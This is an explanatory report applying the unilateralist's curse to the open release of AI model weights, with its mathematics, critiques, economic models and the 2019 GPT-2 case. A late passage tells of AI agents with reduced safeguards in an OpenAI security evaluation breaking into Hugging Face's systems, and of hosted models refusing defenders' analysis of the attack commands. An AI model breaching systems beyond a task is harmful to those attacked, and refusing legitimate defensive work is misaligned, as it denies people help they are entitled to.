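# The unilateralist's curse applied to open release of model weights

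## The 2016 argument and its mathematics

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. The actors disagree about whether the action would help or harm, and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Three philosophers at Oxford named the problem, and writers on AI policy now apply it to the decision to publish a model's weights.

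A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, often at great expense. The finished weights hold the model's capabilities. A developer that keeps them private can still sell access to the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. A developer that releases the weights openly gives up that control. Anyone can download the files, run them on their own machines and train the model further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer can later take down its download page, but it has no way to find and delete all the copies other people have made.

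Publication cannot be undone, which is a reason for care separate from the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises only when several actors can each publish without the others. A developer with no peers would therefore face the irreversibility but not the curse.

### The model

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), first set out the argument. The version usually cited is the journal article *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). It opens with scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. The article also describes real cases. In 1979 the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb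 and printed it, although every government that knew the secret had chosen to keep it. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, which many others could have done but had not.

The model behind these stories has *N* agents, any of whom can carry out the action. The action's true value to the common good is *V\**, which is positive if the action helps on balance and negative if it harms. No agent knows *V\**, but each has an estimate equal to *V\** plus a random error *d*, which is independent of the other agents' errors. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A naive agent acts whenever its own estimate is above zero, and ignores what the others' restraint implies about the action's value.

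Suppose the action is in fact harmful, so that *V\** is below zero. An agent wrongly approves of it only if its error is big enough to lift the estimate over zero, which means an error larger than −*V\**. The chance of such an error is 1 − *F*(−*V\**), and the chance that the agent rightly holds back is *F*(−*V\**). Since the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* agents hold back is that number multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

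P = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues work through the case where errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. The middle column below gives the results, and the columns on either side give results from the same formula for a milder harm and a worse one.

| Naive agents | Chance someone acts, *V\** = −0.5 | *V\** = −1 | *V\** = −2 |
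|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

The risk depends on the size of the harm relative to the noise in people's judgment. If an action is plainly terrible, even among twenty agents, probably none will take it. If it is only slightly bad, someone will almost certainly take it, but the damage will be slight. For twenty agents, the expected loss, which is the chance that someone acts multiplied by the harm, is largest in the middle column, where the harm is serious but still small enough for an honest person to mistake it for a benefit.

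The group rarely fails to take a good action. When *V\** is +1, five naive agents will all hold back about one time in ten thousand, so almost all of the group's mistakes are taking actions it should not have taken.

The bias arises even though every agent in the model wants only the common good and is as likely to underestimate the true value as to overestimate it. It arises because the group's decision depends only on the highest estimate. With five agents and a true value of −1, the average of their estimates tends to be near −1, but the highest is about +0.16 on average. As more agents are added, the average becomes more accurate while the highest estimate moves further from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues present this as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a large group of voters, each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, will nearly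 always reach the right verdict by majority.

Irreversibility is not in the formula, but it makes the problem worse, because an actor who can undo a mistake can limit the harm. The curse still applies to reversible actions in a milder form. People spend effort undoing them, some of the harm may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep doing and undoing the same thing.

### Deciding as if one were the most optimistic

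Economists had already studied the same structure in auctions. When several bidders each estimate what an object is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay, which is called the winner's curse. A bidder who understands this will bid less, based on what the object is probably worth if everyone else valued it lower, a practice called bid shading.

An agent who could act unilaterally can reason in the same way. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the action's value assuming that it is the most optimistic member of the group. That estimate will be lower than its first one, so the agent should act only if its first estimate exceeds a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold as 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

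With two agents, each should be indifferent between acting and not acting when it estimates the action's value at 0.54. The calculation assumes that the values of actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors have the same spread. An agent whose estimate is 0.54 should then expect a value of only 0.27, halfway between its estimate and the average of zero. If it also supposes that the other agent's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero.

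This caution brings a large gain and a fairly small loss. With four naive agents, the chance that at least one takes an action of value −1 is 50%; with a threshold of 1, it falls to about 9%. For an action of value +1, the chance drops from nearly 100% to 94%. But the agents must know how many of them there are, how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same threshold.

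An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, goes further, pointing out that the strong form of the curse applies only to agents who fail to reason like this. The essay takes its proof from the economists Feddersen and Pesendorfer's work on juries. Suppose each scientist in the HIV story gets a private impression, more likely right than wrong, of whether publishing would do good. If all the others follow their impressions, a scientist with a favourable one should reason that their own choice matters only if everyone else stayed silent. In that case, all the others had unfavourable impressions, so this scientist is probably wrong and should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever their impression, their silence carries no information, and a favourable impression is worth acting on after all.

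Agents can escape the circle if each one with a favourable impression acts only some of the time. The essay's example has fifteen agents whose impressions are right three times in four, with the two kinds of mistake equally costly. In the solution, each agent with a favourable impression has about a 15% chance of publishing. A harmful paper is then published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every agent with a favourable impression publishes, and a useful paper goes unpublished about 18% of the time. Adding agents hardly changes the 43% and 18% error rates. Rational agents still do much worse than a simple majority vote, which among the same fifteen agents is wrong less than 2% of the time.

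### Whether people make the correction

Experiments suggest that people only partly correct for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money. In every experiment, the people who could force an outcome on the group had the same goal but different information.

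The researchers found two opposing tendencies. Participants often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative on their own information, even when others might know more. They also disliked the prospect of sole responsibility for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an outcome that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed too often, but fear of blame reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

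*Unilateralist*, a simulation Baldava wrote for a Santa Fe Institute course in July 2025, describes and reproduces one of the games. A reward sits in one of two boxes. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each player privately receives a hint, along with the probability (from 51% to 100%) that it is right, and has to decide how reliable a hint must be before acting on it. The best cut-off is about 75% in a group of three and about 96% in a group of forty, because someone in a group that size will nearly always have a fairly convincing hint that is false. Baldava fits the behaviour of real players, at low stakes, with a cut-off that starts at about 76% and rises to 77%. These figures are a modeller's approximations to the experimental data and deserve only moderate weight, but if they are roughly right, people handle a group of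 three well and barely adjust for a larger one.

Auction experiments support the same conclusion. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from 1994 experiments by the economists Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for an object whose seller knew its value. When the design exposed bidders to the winner's curse, they offered 3.78 on average, while a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. When it did not, they offered 2.03, close to the predicted 2.00. The bidders could evidently do the arithmetic, and erred only when they had to work out what they could infer from winning.

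People seem to get this wrong in two separate ways. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, designed an experiment to tell them apart. Many participants failed to think through the situation in which their decision would count. A similar share overlooked the link between what other people do and what those people know. Telling an actor that others have held back may therefore help with one failure but not the other.

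Some people do learn from their mistakes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites work by Hendricks and colleagues on federal auctions in which firms bid with impressive rationality. But a firm that bids regularly finds out what its mistakes cost, while an actor facing a rare decision with slow consequences gets no such practice.

### The principle of conformity

If individuals correct for the curse only in part, a shared rule might make up the difference. Bostrom and colleagues propose one for what they call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out or block an action whatever the others think. Under their principle of conformity, members should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. The principle also covers blocking because of the spoiler case, where a single veto is enough to stop the action and the most pessimistic member therefore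 decides.

The principle sets a goal but does not specify a method. The obvious method is for the actors to share their data and reasoning and see whether they still disagree. They often will, because well-informed people can argue at length and still differ over whether a project is worth doing. Talking also takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information they would need to share is what they are deciding whether to release.

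People can adjust their beliefs, as in the threshold calculation, without talking to each other. In theory, this could remove disagreement altogether, since the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues put little weight on this in practice. Real people start from different assumptions, and they seldom have a single number for an action's value that they could adjust by the right amount.

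The remaining option is deference in action, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can keep believing that the others are wrong without acting on that belief. In the paper's toy example, the norm is that the tallest person able to take the action decides alone and everyone else abstains. Height is a deliberately silly criterion, unrelated to judgment, but the norm still works because the decision no longer automatically falls to the group's most optimistic member.

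Such rules greatly reduce mistakes in the model. When an action has a value of −1 and five agents choose naively, at least one takes it 58% of the time. The tallest-decides norm cuts that to 16%, the error rate of one person. A majority vote cuts it to about 3%, and acting on the average of the five estimates cuts it to a little over 1%. The drawback is that these procedures miss good actions at the same rates when the value is +1, whereas naive choice almost never misses them.

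In practice, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs where these would cancel the curse, or promoting a majority vote and abiding by it. An actor who cannot reach the others can imagine such a vote and act only if the majority would approve. Biologists came close to this kind of collective decision in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. National law is a weaker remedy for an action with worldwide effects, because if each country defers only to its own rules, the most permissive country decides for the rest.

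It is also unclear who should have a vote. Limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out the people who will bear the consequences, as well as anyone who never built the means to act because they thought the action was a bad idea. Supporters of the action are then overrepresented. And if one party intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others have reason to exclude it. Bostrom and colleagues raise these difficulties but do not resolve them.

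### Mavericks, whistleblowers and institutions

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the consensus, which is a problem for the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have done better. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had followed the principle and imagined a vote among everyone cleared to read the documents, he would presumably have lost, and the papers would have stayed secret.

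The paper gives several replies. People may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. If the imagined vote had included the public, a majority might have sided with Ellsberg. The main reply is that deference to authority and other forces may have held independent action far below the best level, so that the curse, though real, was useful for a time because it pushed the other way. The paper adds that scientists have won honours for originality since the Enlightenment, so those forces may now be weak or gone, at least in science.

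*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the concession but rejects the rest of the argument. It adds Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of beneficial unilateralists, along with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false. It argues that people are still held back by the wish to conform, loyalty to their own side, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything, and that a general rule of deference would hold them back further. It says that people who want to stop an action should argue from its specific harms.

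The essay's examples are weaker than they look because, as a commenter on it pointed out, the model describes people who share a goal and differ in their estimates. Many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed, and Tubman's opponents did not hold slaves because they had misjudged the common good. Cases like these show that defying people with bad aims can be right, which nobody in this debate denies. The list also consists of cases that turned out well. One could make another list of cases that turned out badly, starting with Austin's rabbits, but neither would give a rate of success. The essay's point about specific harms is stronger. The formula shows that a group of naive agents will act too often, but it does not show whether a given action is harmful. Someone who cites the curse still needs to estimate the harm, which is the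 harder task.

In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepts the theory but asks where it applies, observing that society often copes with the problem without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless will probably fail, but the economy still gains from having people who try. In both cases, someone later in the process can stop a mistake while the losses are still tolerable.

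Armstrong argues that the curse matters where no such check exists. He gives three cases: small chances of extreme harm, which institutions encounter too rarely to prepare for; areas with weak regulation, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s; and new technologies, which usually arrive before there are rules for them. In 2016, he thought that future artificial intelligence would fit all three, though the AI of the day did not. He advised large technology companies to weigh the costs and benefits with the curse in mind and not rely on their own first judgment, but he did not tell them to hold back.

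## Do AI laboratories fit the model's assumptions?

When the 2016 model is applied to open weights, the agents are the laboratories that can build an AI model with some dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems without expert help. The action is making that capability public by publishing weights. *V\** is the true value of doing so, and each laboratory has its own estimate of it. A misjudgment by one laboratory is enough to make the capability public.

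The number of laboratories, *N*, depends on the capability in question. Few laboratories can afford to work at the frontier. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. But the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. GPT-3, the most powerful language model available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million to train by one estimate. By September 2022, an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000. For any fixed capability, *N* therefore starts small and grows, so even if a laboratory withholds its weights today, many others will later face the same choice.

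Anyone else who holds a copy of the weights can publish them, so sharing them with selected outsiders adds to *N*. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked onto the internet within about a week.

The 2016 paper's argument extends easily to open weights, but some of the main arguments for caution about open release do not depend on it. Seger and colleagues never name the curse. They argue that some future models may be too dangerous to open because users can strip out the safeguards, developers cannot recall the weights, and later fixes will not reach every copy. These reasons would hold even if only one laboratory existed. When they write about "unilateral" control, they mean the power of large laboratories over the public. They come closer to the curse when they discuss remedies. They say a laboratory that releases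 in stages may lose customers to faster rivals unless regulation binds the whole industry, and they recommend common standards for deciding what to release.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to open. This is a unilateralist situation, though they don't call it one. They conclude that the industry lacks shared standards and that outsiders cannot check whether a company follows its own standards. Inferring that the most optimistic company will tend to decide for the rest is a separate step that requires the assumptions of the 2016 model.

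### Profit

The model assumes that every agent wants the common good, but most AI laboratories are businesses, and they can make money either by withholding weights or by publishing them. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic analysis of release decisions, Commey (2026) points out that hosted access protects subscription revenue, user data and control over what customers build, whether or not it improves safety. Seger and colleagues concede that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain competitive advantage.

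A closed laboratory's restraint is therefore weak evidence that release is dangerous. By the 2016 paper's reasoning, a would-be publisher should consider why everyone else has held back. If the others have held back to protect their subscription revenue, the publisher has learned little about *V\** from their restraint.

Companies can also profit from openness. According to Commey, it can draw developers to a company's platform, undercut a rival's product or establish a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. In 2026 more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter in favour of open weights. The text published by Microsoft (2026) appeals to American leadership, competition and users' control over the technology they rely on. Some of the signatories also sell the chips and cloud computing that open models run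 on. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, accuses open-source developers of using the language of democratization to win exemptions from regulation. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. An interested party can still be right, but its public position is a poor guide to what it privately believes about the risks.

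The curse still applies despite this objection, but in a different form. A laboratory that would never publish, for commercial reasons, is not counted in *N*, while one that profits from publishing is counted and will publish at a lower estimate of the release's value. Suppose a release would do harm of −1, and a laboratory counts its own profit as equal to a public benefit of 0.5. It will publish whenever its estimate is above −0.5, so it is as likely to publish as a naive agent would be if the harm were only −0.5. With five such laboratories, the chance of a wrongful release rises from 58% to 84%.

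The profit motive also causes harm unrelated to the curse. In a footnote to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the curse from cases where self-interested agents make the wrong decision simply because their interests diverge from the common good. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only the share of the harm that it will bear itself. If that share is a tenth, it will publish whenever the extra profit exceeds a tenth of the extra harm, even if it has estimated the harm perfectly. One such laboratory is enough for publication to happen. Asking it to consider its peers' opinions would not help, but making it liable for more of the harm might.

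### Errors in common

The formula also assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. But real laboratories hire from the same pool of researchers, run many of the same benchmarks and read the same papers. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that real agents would probably have overlapping information, and said that allowing for it would make the model far more complex.

A rough way to allow for shared errors is to assume that the errors of any two laboratories have a correlation of 0.5. Half the variance in each estimate then comes from an error that all the laboratories share, and half from an error specific to that laboratory. The table shows the chance that at least one laboratory publishes when the true value is −1. The figures for correlated errors are this report's calculation.

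| Laboratories | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

Five laboratories whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as likely to produce a wrongful release as three whose errors are independent. Correlation weakens the curse, but the risk still rises as more laboratories join unless their errors are identical. The value of 0.5 is illustrative. Laboratories reach different decisions about similar models, which suggests that their judgments are not identical, though commercial reasons will explain some of the difference.

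Shared errors can be a worse problem than independent ones if they are optimistic. Suppose every laboratory overrates the benefit of release by 1, on top of its individual error. A release with a true value of −1 now looks neutral on average. A single laboratory would publish it half the time, and at least one of five would do so 97% of the time. A majority vote among the five would approve it half the time, compared with about 3% without the shared bias. The remedies in the 2016 paper therefore lose most of their effect. Bostrom and colleagues correctly call this kind of optimism "unrelated to the curse", since it would mislead even a laboratory that had no peers. Detecting it requires someone outside the group who does not share the bias.

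### Releases and their substitutes

The model also assumes a single action whose value is the same whoever takes it. But the second AI model released with a given capability adds less than the first, because people who want the capability already have it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) made an influential argument from this that the risk that matters is marginal risk, meaning what a release adds beyond what substitutes already make possible. These substitutes include closed models, earlier open releases and other technologies. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that this was the right way to judge openness.

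OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss on practical troubleshooting questions in biology before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open models already available from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. On that measure, the release added little to what was already available.

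The first release of a capability therefore carries most of the value or harm. Later releases matter much less, but they can still do harm. If each laboratory compares its model only with what is already public, capabilities can spread through a series of releases that each seem too small to withhold. At least one laboratory is also more likely to mistake a harm for a benefit when the harm is small, unless laboratories can judge small steps more accurately than large ones.

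Marginal risk also differs between users. A foreign intelligence service that cannot get a withheld model may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or download a rival's release. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have none of those options. Commey models this difference by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if the adversaries' λ is higher.

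In one of Commey's examples, adversaries take six months on average to find a substitute for the withheld capability (λ = 2), and defenders take two years (λ = 0.5). After a year of withholding, the adversaries have an 86% chance of having found one and the defenders a 39% chance. Immediate publication would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 14 percentage points for the adversaries and 61 for the defenders, so withholding mostly delays the defenders. But if the capability is five times as useful to the adversaries, their weighted gain is five times 0.135, or about 0.68, which exceeds the defenders' 0.61. A third group, opportunistic attackers, would hardly ever find a substitute on their own, so they gain almost the whole capability from release.

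Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, in which the laboratory keeps the weights private and offers hosted or vetted use;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later;
- immediate open-weight release with default safeguards, which experts can remove but which deter some casual misuse;
- immediate open-weight release with minimal restrictions.

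The window helps only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, defenders have about an 11% chance of finishing first within a one-year window.

Commey then ran the model on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the rates of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Release with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data, so these shares are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Widening the input ranges raises the share for controlled access to 32.3%, and narrowing them cuts it to 7.7%. That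 share also depends heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that input's range to 38.2% in the highest.

The percentages should have almost no influence on a real decision. The model is useful because it turns a vague dispute about openness into questions that people could try to answer, such as how long a hospital or a criminal group would need to find a substitute for a particular AI model.

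In Commey's model, a laboratory decides alone, and other laboratories matter only because their releases help everyone find substitutes faster. This exposes a difficulty for the argument from the curse. When there are many laboratories, a wrongful release is more likely, but each laboratory also achieves less by holding back. If a rival will publish an equivalent model within months, withholding only delays access until then. Bostrom and colleagues define their principle of conformity by what would happen if every agent followed it, so it is less useful to a laboratory whose rivals don't follow it. Such a laboratory has to judge how much good the delay does and who benefits.

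### When the most pessimistic decides

A group can also err by blocking a release that would have done good. The mathematics of this "spoiler" case is the same with the sign reversed. If a release has a true value of +1 and five bodies each hold a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may reflect an honest minority view of the common good.

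If a laboratory needed separate approval from its safety team, its lawyers, its board and regulators in several countries, any one of them could block a good release. Its competitors elsewhere might need nobody's approval, so their bad releases would go ahead. A majority vote avoids both the bias against release and the bias towards it, which is a reason to prefer it to requiring everyone's approval.

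A laboratory can reverse a decision to withhold but not a decision to publish, which favours some caution. Delay still has drawbacks, and in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Brooks (2025) argues that advocates of caution underrate them. If the best models are always closed, everyone who needs one must rent it from a few companies, an arrangement he calls "digital feudalism". Users cannot inspect such a model for hidden faults, adapt it freely to their own work or keep all their data from the provider. Brooks notes that developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

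Brooks also argues that apparently neutral rules weigh more heavily on open developers. Companies that have published their weights cannot control who uses their models, so they cannot comply with licensing rules, export controls or liability for misuse as companies offering hosted access can. He would therefore permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce.

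Brooks's August 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages now looks weaker. In July 2026, AI agents running with reduced safeguards in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI's investigation identified an unreleased research model as the main driver. But as Commey recounts, the same incident showed how restrictions can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the commercial hosted models it used refused to process the attack commands, so its team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. This is the kind of harm from restrictions that Brooks had in mind, although a single incident cannot show how often it happens.

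Brooks's argument conflicts with the curse less than it seems to, because he objects mainly to governments restricting open models on thin evidence, while the curse is a reason for a laboratory to be cautious before it publishes. He would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release, with the results shared with government institutes and the reasons for the decision recorded. Such measures would give laboratories some of the shared information that Bostrom and colleagues recommend as a first defence.

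Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a different argument against early restriction. It expects open weights to prove unsustainable but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that governments resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly to the first one. AI-assisted hacking or bioterrorism would probably cause limited damage before it caused a catastrophe, so on this view the limited damage would prompt restrictions in time. The post admits that bioterrorism might be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for any such warning to arrive. A ban passed after the first attack would also come too late to remove existing copies, although it would stop the next release.

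## What happened when OpenAI withheld GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2, which many other groups were also able to build. About seven months later, two of them had published comparable models. GPT-2 is primitive beside current models, but the people involved explained their decisions in unusual detail. Much of that detail comes from Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, some of them anonymous.

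### From February to November 2019

GPT-2 could continue a few lines of text with several coherent paragraphs, which earlier models did badly. One senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane about using it to write fake news about Brexit and being alarmed at how good the results were. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* and said it would not release the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It published a small version with 117 million parameters and held back three larger ones, the largest with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's staff were unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was, but they also wanted to get the field used to caution before more dangerous models arrived. In May the company described its policy as a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions over time and watch what people did with each.

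In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. The project had taken less than two months. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team kept its largest model off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after doing little more than searching the web for their names. It also published the code for training such models, which OpenAI had not done.

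Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, then decided against it. On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy. On most tests it scored between OpenAI's largest version and its second largest, which OpenAI had already released. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains that they adapted Grover's code and reused most of its settings. Although the Washington team had held back part of its work on Grover, it had released most of what others needed.

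In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Some critics of OpenAI had thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to a propagandist, but CTRL's users could tell it to write in the style of an online forum for conspiracy theories. The Grover team then released its largest model too, saying that similar ones were already available. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it.

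### Leahy's decision

Leahy had taught himself machine learning. He put about 200 hours into his copy and spent €600 to €800 preparing data and running tests, as he recounts in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). Google lent him the computing power for the main training run, which he valued at around $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a big organization hoarding information, and that its secrecy made copying the model more attractive. He promised to publish on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to", and asked readers for counterarguments.

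Leahy also emailed OpenAI. By the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and two of GPT-2's developers. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than the company had in public, and brought up Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was somewhat more worried about the model but still inclined to publish.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, then argued that the precedent mattered more than the direct harm from publishing GPT-2, which he agreed would probably be small. He said that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that its developers would need time to make it safe without feeling rushed. OpenAI had made an early attempt to establish a norm of allowing developers that time. Leahy realized that he could become famous as the first person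 to break the norm, and he changed his mind at once.

In the 2016 paper's terms, the call with OpenAI was an attempt to change Leahy's belief. The new information moved his estimate of the harm, but not far enough. After talking to Shlegeris, he held the model back while still believing most of what he had written in favour of releasing it, which looks like deference in action rather than in belief. But Shlegeris had also pointed out a downside he had overlooked, the damage to a norm, so his view of the release had changed even though his view of the model largely had not. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that trained a similar model, is a purer case of deference. It wrote that people were overrating the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's release schedule anyway out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.

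A 2019 post on the forum LessWrong praised Leahy's conduct as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse, because he had explained himself and listened to the replies before overruling OpenAI. One commenter thought he should have contacted the company privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. The post's author replied that Shlegeris would probably not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, and later said Shlegeris had confirmed this.

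With OpenAI's help, Leahy found that his copy was far weaker than he had thought. On one test, the original had a perplexity of 8.6 and the copy 109. Perplexity is a standard measure of roughly how many equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy judged the copy less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had already published, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one. Another LessWrong commenter suspected that the poor results had made it easier to give up the release.

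The post therefore overstated what Leahy's restraint had achieved. He behaved much as the 2016 paper recommends, but one person's restraint does little when many others can release a model. With ten naive agents and a true value of −1, persuading one of them to abstain lowers the chance of publication only from 82% to 79%. The Brown students released their model about ten weeks later.

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trains and publishes open models. In a post, EleutherAI called limiting access to language models "a misguided attempt at security", although Leahy has since said that the group also withheld some of its findings.

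### Why coordination failed

Shevlane's interviews and documents cover eight groups other than OpenAI that worked on models like GPT-2 in 2019. Six of them withheld their largest model at first.

| Group | Largest model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grover team | Withheld until September | Did not want to upset colleagues who thought it dangerous |
| Hugging Face | Withheld | Fairness to OpenAI, which it expected to publish soon |
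| AI21 Labs | Withheld | Respect for OpenAI's judgment |
| NVIDIA | Withheld, but published training code | Fear of bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| Facebook and Harvard researchers | Withheld | Unknown |
| Leahy | Withheld | The precedent |
| Brown students | Published in August | Others could copy GPT-2 anyway, and such models help detect fake text |
| Salesforce | Published in September | Helps researchers check results and prepare defences |

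Two publishers were enough to defeat the restraint of the rest, as the model predicts. But the table shows that Grover's lead author, AI21 and Leahy, like the two groups that published, doubted the models would do much direct harm. If the eight had voted on whether release was dangerous, OpenAI might well have lost, whereas in the usual picture of the curse a few optimists overrule a worried majority. The publishers differed from the others more in their willingness to break with OpenAI than in their optimism. An outsider who counted the groups holding back would therefore have overestimated how many thought the danger serious.

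The Brown students argued for publishing because so many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding it would not keep it from attackers. The 2016 paper treats the number of capable groups as a reason for caution, and both inferences are sound. The students were right that their release would add less if others were about to follow, but they couldn't be sure that others would. They had emailed GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team. Salesforce didn't discuss its own release with that team either, but it did consult staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members across the industry. The staff gave it a list of questions to consider and did not recommend release. Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

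Shevlane blames much of the failure on the way AI research works. Progress comes in small published steps, so a team that wanted to copy GPT-2 could find most of the methods in the literature. Nearly 500 organizations had papers at one large conference in 2020, and more than half of the papers came only from university researchers. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Researchers build careers on papers, and a model that OpenAI had called dangerous was an excellent subject for one. Companies could more easily restrain their researchers because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about the consequences.

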